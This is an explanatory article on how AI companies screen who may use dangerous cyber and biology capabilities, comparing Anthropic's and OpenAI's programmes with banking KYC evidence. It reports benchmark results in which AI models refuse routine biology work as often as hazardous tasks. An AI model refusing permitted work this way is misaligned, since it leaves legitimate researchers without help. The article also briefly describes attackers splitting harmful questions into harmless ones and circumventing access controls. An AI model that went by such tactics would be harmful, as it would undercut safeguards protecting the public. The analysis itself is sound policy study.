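# Screening which people get access to dangerous AI capabilities

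## What is access screening meant to decide?

Access screening means deciding, before or during use, whether a particular person or organisation may use a restricted capability of an AI model. It matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and most of the argument about it concerns cyber attack and biology. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that leading AI companies now sell their strongest cyber models but choose who gets the full capabilities. It is a hard question whether anyone can tell the few who would do harm from the many who would not, and it gets harder because people who discuss it often have different things in mind.

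The companies are in this position because the capabilities are dual use, meaning that the same skill can protect or harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code. A programmer needs the answer to fix the flaws, and a thief needs it to break in. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, the question of which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Vaccine research depends on such questions, and so would an attempt to make a virus that evades the immune system. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, raises the same worry about specialised biological tools, including some that guide vaccine development, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026).

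In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reject refusing everyone as a trivial solution because it gives up on being helpful. Even partial refusal blocks a lot of legitimate work. Wintermute (2026) and 15 co-authors built BioSecBench-Refusal from 61 routine analyses adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that resemble research but conceal a hazard. They ran it on 16 combinations of a model and the software around it. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and many refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. In those cases, a refusal is almost no help in identifying which tasks are dangerous. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which presents the same test, quotes a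 bioengineer whose "daily experience is one of frustration", and a Lassa fever vaccine researcher makes a similar complaint in *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*.

In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cybersecurity capabilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's control. If one company then refuses everyone access to its models, the defenders who rely on them lose access, while a determined attacker can download another model.

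A company cannot reliably tell attackers from honest users by reading each request more closely. Wybitul points out that an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into mundane ones, each of which an honest student might ask. Whatever a user says about their job or purpose may also be made up, so the company needs information about the person from outside the conversation. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reflects this in its scoring, with one class of test prompts covering biology that models should refuse to the general public but allow to verified researchers.

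### Four questions inside one check

"Verified" hides a lot. A company that vets an applicant may be trying to answer any of four questions.

- *Who is this person?* A passport, a company register or a list of sanctioned parties can settle it, up to the quality of the documents. This is the business of a know-your-customer check (KYC), which AI companies have borrowed from banking.
- *Is their need real?* The applicant should have work that calls for the capability and belong to an organisation that exists. A legitimacy check looks for an employer's confirmation, a publication record or a professional certificate.
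- *Do they mean harm?* Intent screening tries to judge this from tests, interviews, records or behaviour. No register holds the answer.
- *Will they keep the capability secure?* A hospital's security team may be entirely honest and still lose its password to someone who is not.

Writers on the subject often treat these as the same thing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes KYC as a practice "used to verify the identity and intent of clients", but the steps it lists, such as identity checks and paperwork on the planned AI project, establish only who clients are and what they say they intend. Shah and colleagues pair "identity and trustworthiness" in a single phrase. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates them more clearly in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which requires applicants to prove who they are, describe their security work and attest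 to controls such as multi-factor authentication. On intent, the rules prohibit any request with "stated malicious intent", but that rule only catches attackers who disclose their intent.

The gap between need and intent matters most, as a hypothetical case shows. A virologist has worked for eighteen years at a public research institute. Her passport is genuine, her papers are good, her biosafety certificate is current, and her head of department will confirm by telephone that her project needs the model. Last spring the institute closed her programme and gave a rival the credit for her main result, and she has begun to think about revenge. She passes the identity and legitimacy checks without anyone lying. But every fact in her file is also true of a colleague who bears no grudge, so screeners cannot use the file to tell them apart. Adding the grievance to the file would not help much, since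 most people whose employers treat them badly never hurt anyone.

The first two questions are still useful. Shah and colleagues worry that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause severe harm, and most of those added would be people without a laboratory, a certificate or a head of department. A legitimacy check shuts many of them out. It still lets in skilled insiders, who may need the model's help less but can do more with it.

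A report that Anthropic published in September 2026 suggests that such insiders exist. The company had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Anthropic's wording leaves open what each scientist intended, but real expertise was clearly not enough to settle whether someone should have access. Identity checks had failed too. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports that the users "circumvented controls" meant to keep people in certain parts of the world off the service. If states were behind the attempts, as TechSpot's headline says, an employer's letter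 would have been no protection, because the employer may be the one seeking the weapon.

### Two ways to be wrong

A screen can make two kinds of error. A wrong refusal turns away a legitimate applicant, and a missed attacker is someone the company lets in who would use the capability to cause serious harm. Demanding more proof from applicants usually means fewer missed attackers but more wrong refusals, and demanding less does the opposite. This tradeoff exists only if the screen has some ability to tell the two groups apart, and the BioSecBench-Refusal results show that a system can do badly on both counts at once. Those results concern tasks rather than people, so they don't show how well a check on applicants would work, but they are a reason not to assume that strictness alone brings safety.

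The mix of errors a screen makes depends heavily on the base rate, the share of applicants who are attackers. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten are attackers, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the screen is implausibly good, catching all ten attackers and wrongly refusing only 1% of the 9,990 honest applicants, or about 100 people. The company then refuses about 110 applicants, and about ten in eleven of them are honest.

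The other quantity is the validity coefficient, which is the correlation between a test score and the behaviour the test is meant to predict. A coefficient of 0 means there is no relation, and 1 means the prediction is perfect. For example, a test might label 100 of 200 employees "risky", when 100 of the 200 will break a serious rule within the year. With a coefficient of 0, 50 people in each group break a rule. With a coefficient of 0.3, 65 of those labelled risky do, and 35 of the others. An employer who hires by the hundred could make good use of that, although the test has put 70 of the 200 people in the wrong group. In this example one person in two breaks a rule, but among applicants for a dangerous AI capability the rate of misuse might be one in a thousand, or far lower. The same coefficient would then be much less help in finding the person who would misuse it.

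### From banks to AI models

Customer checks of this kind developed in finance. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and later laws, American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns a corporate client, look harder at risky customers, keep watching accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people split their money into smaller sums, much as Wybitul's attacker splits a harmful question into harmless ones. When a bank opens an account, it learns a fairly narrow set of facts, namely who the customer is, who stands behind the customer, and whether either appears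 on a list. It comes to suspect what the money is for largely by watching the account afterwards.

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to extend KYC to companies that rent out the computing power needed to train frontier models, which they credit Microsoft with proposing earlier. The checks would have applied to very few customers, at first only those training models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Egan and Heim assumed that a check could establish a customer's identity and ownership, but claimed little about its ability to establish intent. They thought names and owners would be easy to obtain because any such firm already has this information on hand for its bank. A provider can also ask customers to state what they plan to do, but that is "difficult to verify in practice", partly because cloud companies sell privacy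 and some have made it technically impossible for themselves to look at a customer's data.

In 2025 several authors proposed similar checks for the users of models. These users are far more numerous and varied than a handful of firms with $50 million to spend, and they include individuals with no corporate records. The authors also expected the checks to accomplish more.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes giving virologists with legitimate needs access to dual-use capabilities "after proper verification", and allowing companies to lift safeguards for business customers. The working assumption is that a real need is good enough evidence of harmlessness. The paper acknowledges that verification is difficult, and lists validating know-your-customer (KYC) information among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which are open-ended and have no purely technical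 fix.

Shah and colleagues go furthest towards judging the person. Besides checking official ID and lists of known terrorists, they suggest searching the media for an applicant's name and reading the applicant's past queries for a "track record of safe queries". Applicants would also submit a statement of intended use, and the company would keep checking their use against it. This treats past conduct as a guide to future conduct. That seems reasonable for a user with a long history, but it helps little with newcomers and could miss the virologist with the grudge, who would have years of harmless queries.

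Wybitul's proposal makes the check depend on how sensitive the subject is. For moderately sensitive material, an identity check costing under $2 a user would be enough, mainly to keep an audit trail and deter misuse. For the most sensitive material, users would need something like a government certificate for work with dangerous pathogens, as evidence that they can handle such material responsibly. That credential is a proof of competence. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version of the scheme, requiring verification for every pathogen-related question, would affect only 0.85% of queries. The scheme was untested when Wybitul described it, but Wybitul expects that attackers "would need legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting". Most attackers lack such credentials, but a virologist would have them.

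### Deterrence, delay and traceability

Screening might serve purposes besides catching attackers before they get access. Shah and colleagues describe the goal more broadly as making access "difficult or unappealing" for people who would misuse it. The other proposals contain three aims that do not require knowing an applicant's intentions.

Deterrence works on attackers who fear punishment. Someone who has to hand over a passport knows that the police could later question them, and may give up or never apply. Deterrence works much less well on a group that a government protects, or on a person who expects to die in the attack.

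Screening delays misuse by making it slower to regain access once it has been revoked. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a company can revoke the access of a user who tries to get round its safeguards, and that the user must then pass another identity check to return. Getting a new identity takes longer than opening a new anonymous account, which anyone can do in minutes. The value of this delay varies by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time, and the same models, to repair the flaws that an attacker would have used. Biology has fewer quick repairs, and Shah and colleagues consider defence there especially difficult.

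Traceability means that investigators can connect a use of the model to someone accountable for it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) makes this a condition of access to the most powerful tier. The paper treats who may have a capability as a separate question from how capable a system may become. Traceability helps most against attackers who strike repeatedly, because identifying them after the first attack can prevent the next. After a single catastrophic release of a pathogen, it would mainly help prosecute those responsible.

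A company that cannot judge intent could still partly achieve all three aims if the account is in the right name and the person named is the one using it. A stolen account undermines all three and leads investigators to the wrong person.

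## What do AI companies check today?

Anthropic and OpenAI each run trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and for biology, which give vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that ordinary users do not get. Google has taken a similar step with a limited release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Before the current programmes, in 2025, Anthropic already let some users have models without its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous answers. Its staff vetted those users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. The lists of requirements are now much longer, but most requirements still concern who applicants are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts.

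### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Ordinary users can still use those models to review code and patch known flaws, but the safeguards may stop them from analysing malware or proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Until October 2026, Anthropic had two schemes for people with a good reason to do this kind of restricted work.

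Project Glasswing, which began in April, gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that Anthropic had not released to the public. In June the company added about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic". For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations by how much they have to protect is a strong test of need, and a company that runs a power grid has obvious reasons not to want it hacked, but this test does not assess the individual engineers who will use the model.

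The other scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, loosened the safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable at cyber work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a way to share the stronger model's abilities without giving customers direct access to it. A customer points a product called Claude Security at its own code, Mythos 5 scans the code in the background, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly and steer it towards an attack. Who the customers are matters less if they see only this output, but it still matters somewhat, because a detailed list of flaws in widely used code would also interest an attacker.

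On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers. The upper two tiers are for red teams, which have permission to attack their own organisation's or a client's systems to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
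| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models, but Anthropic loosens their safeguards by a different amount in each. If an organisation asks for a higher tier but so far qualifies only for a lower one, it gets the lower tier while the review continues.

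Anthropic's rules for its Defense tier require individuals to prove their identity with a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and they may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. To show need, applicants describe their security work, but the published requirements do not include a certificate or a publication. Organisations also attest that their staff sign in with more than a password and that they replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. The target for a review is two days, in which a reviewer can compare documents and perhaps look up an employer, but can hardly investigate a person.

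The Red Team tier requires much more evidence of need, and the evidence depends on the applicant. An established testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such an item must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a client reference, a redacted statement of work or a redacted test report from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must show that the company has a real security programme, for example through a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for a year. The company must also name the team and its leader, confirm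 that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide some proof of the team's skill. Anthropic wants evidence it can check in a public register or directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

These requirements make it slow and expensive to fake a testing firm. They are much less effective against a real firm that has turned malicious, since a skilled criminal may have the same certificates and CVE credits.

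The Red Team tier also has stricter security rules. Applicants attest that staff use company accounts on devices the company controls, that the company limits outgoing network traffic, and that it runs background checks. For Specialized Access, they add single sign-on and malware protection, show that they have authority to test systems of this kind, and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an applicant. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet every member of this tier, according to Reuters in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Project Glasswing members move into this tier without having to seek approval again for current models.

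The identity check covers the organisation and the person who applies on its behalf. After approval, an administrator can add colleagues without a new application, and on Anthropic's Team plan access automatically covers everyone in the organisation. At the two upper tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, and an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Many users at a large company may therefore never have shown Anthropic any identification. Anthropic relies on the employer to vouch for them, an arrangement with a longer history in biosecurity.

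Approved users still face limits. No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Approval does not change the safeguards on biology, and it covers only work on the member's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

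Members must also let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse. By default, human reviewers examine what the automatic systems flag. However, organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work in the programme. Anthropic then has fewer records to check if an employee of one of these organisations turns out to be an attacker.

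Honest applicants can fail because of their circumstances. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules, from October, lists the laws an organisation operates under, the risk that someone could compel it to give access, and the risk that it might pass capabilities on. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These criteria make sense where the danger is that a government will pressure an honest firm.

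Anthropic lets anyone it refuses apply again after seven days, and recommends this to applicants who have stronger evidence or whose situation has changed. The rule is humane to honest applicants who sent the wrong document, but it also lets an attacker find out which documents failed and spend the week getting better ones.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as an "identity and trust-based framework". By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model for security work. The programme is now part of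 the Daybreak product line. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members of its AI security club* reported that it gained two tiers, Blue and Red, in August.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier makes general-purpose models refuse less often during defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security, and allows authorised penetration testing and exploit development. One of those models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception. The newest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards at the Blue tier. A lone researcher can therefore get looser safeguards on Anthropic's most cyber-capable models but not on OpenAI's latest.

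An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. In the set-up steps that OpenAI describes, the applicant first registers two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps. The applicant can then no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by text message. The next step is an identity check, which includes a government ID and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Finally, the applicant chooses which key to use for Daybreak. Completing all the steps does not guarantee approval.

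OpenAI requires that the secret stored on the key cannot leave the device, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. The key must also supply signed proof of its make and model when the user registers it. Accounts are much harder to steal as a result, because a thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't log in without the key. Members also can't casually post login details for strangers to use. However, a member who wants to help an attacker can still hand over the key or use the account on the attacker's behalf.

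Organisations follow a different route. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the account they will use. The person who submits the form goes through a government ID check. OpenAI also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours a firm that defends many others over one that is merely harmless. A contract or purchase alone does not secure access. Members may not build Daybreak into anything their customers use, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

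Governments have their own version of the programme, and they too may use it only for defence. OpenAI's terms prohibit uses including offensive operations, sabotage and data theft. The programme is not open to applicants in every region, and *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also restricting organisations and jurisdictions it considers higher-risk.

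OpenAI publishes much less than Anthropic about what counts as good evidence. Its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. One argument for this secrecy is that attackers could use a public list of acceptable documents to learn what to collect. But an honest applicant who fails cannot tell whether the problem was a blurry photograph, their country or a database record.

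### Access for biology

Biologists go through separate schemes. Researchers can apply to Anthropic for advanced capabilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The terms of OpenAI's scheme place much of the burden on the applicant's employer.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations that want to use its general models for legitimate work in the life sciences. GPT-Rosalind, a model with stronger biological abilities, has a separate application. The organisation has to prove its identity, and the person applying has to prove their affiliation and their authority to act for it. OpenAI also asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A hospital that wants help designing a diagnostic test would easily meet this requirement, but a property company would presumably have to explain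 why it needs the same help.

To address insider threats, OpenAI asks the organisation to attest on the form that it has channels for reporting misconduct, periodically reviews who has access, and runs background checks "where appropriate". The form also covers a named person who leads on insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

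These terms are the closest either company comes to catching the virologist with a grudge, whose credentials are all genuine. OpenAI can't notice her resentment, but her head of department might, or a colleague who knows where to report a concern. Whether they do depends on the institute. OpenAI requires the institute to state that it has these controls and can ask for documents, but the named lead for insider threats may be an experienced security officer or a busy administrator who only agreed to be listed.

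### Does any programme test intent?

The two companies verify identity with documents and selfies, real need with certificates, accreditations and test reports, and security with hardware keys, limits on users and attested controls. For intent, they rely mostly on applicants to describe what they plan to do and promise not to do anything else. Neither company's published requirements include a test of intent, such as an interview about motives, an integrity test (a questionnaire that employers use to predict theft and rule-breaking) or character references.

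Such statements are useful even though attackers can lie in them. Under OpenAI's terms, false information is a material breach of contract, and the customer is liable for third-party claims if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the rules. The risk of losing access and money deters a business with assets from lying on the form, but not a shell company set up for one attack.

Three other measures bear on intent less directly. Anthropic expects employers to run background checks at its upper tiers and attest to them, but its list of documents to prepare does not include the results. OpenAI does not define its "trust verification". It might cover an applicant's past use of its models, as Google DeepMind's researchers have suggested, or it might be little more than a fraud check. Finally, monitoring after admission can catch people who start to act like attackers. Of the three, only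 monitoring produces new evidence about what a person is trying to do, but by then the person already has the capability.

A certified tester at a registered security firm who planned to sell his findings to criminals could therefore meet every published requirement for Red Team Access, much as the virologist would pass her checks. OpenAI tells companies in its application form that it expects the checks, alongside its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent all of it.

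### June 2026: the US government steps in

The US government's role in Anthropic's top tier follows a month in which officials directly decided who could use new models. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. On 9 June, Axios reported, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models for the general public. Fable 5 blocked some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and passed them to an older model. Anthropic also offered Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

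Days later it took both models offline. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (AsiaOne, 2026) that Anthropic was complying with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic describes the order more broadly, as an export control directive "to suspend all access". Even the narrower order would have been hard to follow without shutting out everyone, because a company can't sort its ordinary users by nationality overnight if they have never shown a passport. Nationality is also a crude guide to danger, since screening by it excludes a hospital's security team in an allied country but admits a domestic criminal.

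On 26 June OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers the Trump administration had approved. There were about 20 at first, none of whom OpenAI named. The company argued that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. It acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to letting it "become the long-term default".

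Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News reported that all of them were American, and that the suspension had left defenders of critical infrastructure without the model's most advanced abilities. Fable 5, which was less powerful and built to be safer, stayed offline. This makes some sense, because Mythos 5 was going to a short list of known organisations, while Fable 5 would have been available to anyone.

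Many security experts were not persuaded. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The White House replied that it was still working with the AI companies. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the alarm. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April and said he had created a cyber weapon. Sacks acknowledged that there was "some truth to it".

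The strictest limits did not last. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the government had lifted its export controls and Anthropic was preparing to bring Fable 5 back worldwide. OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol for general use with standard safeguards. The joint vetting for Specialized Access remains, so the government still helps decide who gets the fewest restrictions, though for a much smaller group of users.

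### Choosing the defenders

Trahan complained about officials, and people in the security industry made a similar complaint about the companies. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because a security firm's success, which used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, now depends partly on whether an AI company lets it use the best model. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also benefits the companies commercially, since they can sell dangerous capabilities to selected customers while keeping them from the public.

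Even a screen that kept out every criminal could give some honest firms an advantage over others. Glasswing's criterion made this hard to avoid because it was based on how many people an attack could affect, so a small security company with good ideas but few clients would have scored badly.

The companies answer that the restrictions are temporary and that they are widening access. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at the launch of Fable 5 and that this would hinder some legitimate security work. In June, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. OpenAI's stated aim, as Axios quoted it, was to make its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". The October tiers partly support this answer, since a freelance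 researcher who had no route into Glasswing can now apply for a Mythos model with a passport and a description of the work. But Red Team and Specialized Access are still closed to individuals, regardless of skill.

### Missing figures

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states on its programme pages how many people or organisations have applied, what share it has refused, how many have appealed and with what results, or how many members have lost access for misuse. The available figures cover who got in and what they achieved. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. This is good evidence that access helps defenders, but it doesn't measure how well the companies screen applicants.

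Both companies acknowledge mistakes. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* told users that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and offered an appeal form. Anthropic's current rules direct refused applicants to submit a new application instead. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and asked those users to apply again, without promising approval. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected, or whether the fault had admitted people who should have failed verification.

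AI companies could fairly easily estimate how often they refuse legitimate applicants. They could thoroughly investigate a random sample of rejected applications and publish the share that turned out to be legitimate. Attackers who were approved are harder to count, because a company learns of them only when its monitoring or the police catch one.

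## What does an identity check establish, and how often does it fail?

AI companies rarely learn which of the people they approved were attackers, so the best evidence on identity checks comes from businesses that have used them longer. Researchers have posed as dubious customers of company-formation agents, banks and DNA manufacturers, and counted how many were willing to do business. Which of their findings apply to AI depends on which part of the check failed.

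### What a pass proves

An online identity check usually begins with a photograph of a passport, driving licence or identity card. Software, and sometimes a human reviewer, looks for signs of forgery, such as a mismatch between the printed name and the coded lines at the bottom of a passport. Next, the applicant takes a live selfie, and the software compares the face with the photo on the document and tries to confirm that a living person, rather than a picture or a video, is in front of the camera. The company then checks the name against lists of barred parties, such as people and firms under government sanctions. If the applicant is an organisation, the company also looks it up in an official business register and may ask who owns it.

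Someone who passes an identity check has shown that, on the day of the check, they had a document that looked genuine, their face resembled the photo on it, and the name was not on the lists the company searched. The company doesn't know who will use the account next week or who gives the applicant instructions. The lists are also a weak filter, because they contain only people some authority has already identified.

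A first-time attacker with a clean record and a genuine passport will pass an identity check even when the check works correctly. A virologist with a grudge, for example, is who she says she is and is on no watchlist. Sharper cameras and better forgery detection would not stop her, because they help only against impostors, people posing as someone else. Nobody knows what share of attackers are impostors, and most of the available evidence is about impostors and about firms that never asked for identification.

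### Thousands of requests for anonymous companies

One large test of customer checks concerns shell companies, which have no real business of their own. Most are legal, but a shell company can hold a bank account and property in its own name, which makes it very useful to a money launderer if nobody can trace its owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure authorities can find out who controls a company. In practice this depends on the agents who set companies up, because few others collect the information.

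Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether the agents do so. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a new company would cost and which identity documents the agent would need. Every consultant wanted limited liability, lower taxes and confidentiality. The researchers varied the rest of the email at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant lived in a country such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treat as a warning sign.

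To comply fully, an agent had to ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% who asked for none. The rest of the 48% asked for weaker identification. The table gives some results from the international sample as a share of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | Would sell with no ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused | Did not reply |
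|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Agents reacted to the hint of terrorism mostly by not answering. Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the 13-point rise in non-response probably reflects suspicion. The consultant also got fewer replies when his email hinted at corruption, but agents were just as likely to offer him an anonymous company as they were without the hint, and less likely to ask for certified documents. Reminding agents of the rule did not make them more likely to follow it.

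Findley and colleagues turn the results into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer must approach before one offers an untraceable company. It was 12 in the international sample and about 11 in the United States. Some of the strictest agents were in places with a reputation for secrecy. A customer shopping in offshore centres would have to try more than 25 agents, against about 10 in the rich countries that founded the FATF, according to Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*

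That paper also covers a second round, from 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 new approaches. Governments had tightened their rules between the rounds, yet the share of agents willing to sell without identification rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds drew on different pools of agents, so these figures are weak evidence of decline, but they show no clear improvement.

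Banks did somewhat better. In *Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2025) set up a dozen companies and tried to open accounts for them, sending more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks. They varied how risky the company looked and how much revenue it claimed to have. The banks responded to risk, though the effects were small, and higher claimed revenue did not sway them.

These failure rates don't carry over to AI companies. The worst agents failed because they never asked for a document, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do ask. An attacker also has fewer sellers to try, because few companies sell the most capable models, at least until an open-weight model catches up. At the international rate of 8.4%, someone who wrote to 30 agents would have about a 93% chance of at least one offer without ID, if the agents decided independently. With three sellers, the chance would be about 23%.

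The experiment matters more directly when an organisation applies. A registration number shows that a company exists, but the register may not show who really controls it. Britain's public register of company owners required no proof when Findley and colleagues wrote about it in 2022, and it listed one owner as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An AI company that checks only a firm's legal name, address and number could approve a shell company with valid papers. Anthropic requires small testing firms to show a year of registration and a client reference, which makes it harder for a shell company to pass. An ID check on the person who applies also helps, but that person may be an employee who has never met the real owner.

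### How much criminal money do the rules catch?

Banking has tested KYC for longer than any other industry, and critics often cite a single small percentage as the result. UN News (2011) reported estimates from the UN's drugs and crime office that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities were seizing or freezing much less than 1% of illicit flows. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the policy reduces criminal finances by less than 0.1% and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered. European estimates are higher. Europol, the EU's police agency, calculated that authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits (Statewatch, 2016). More recently, the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) put the confiscation rate at about 2%.

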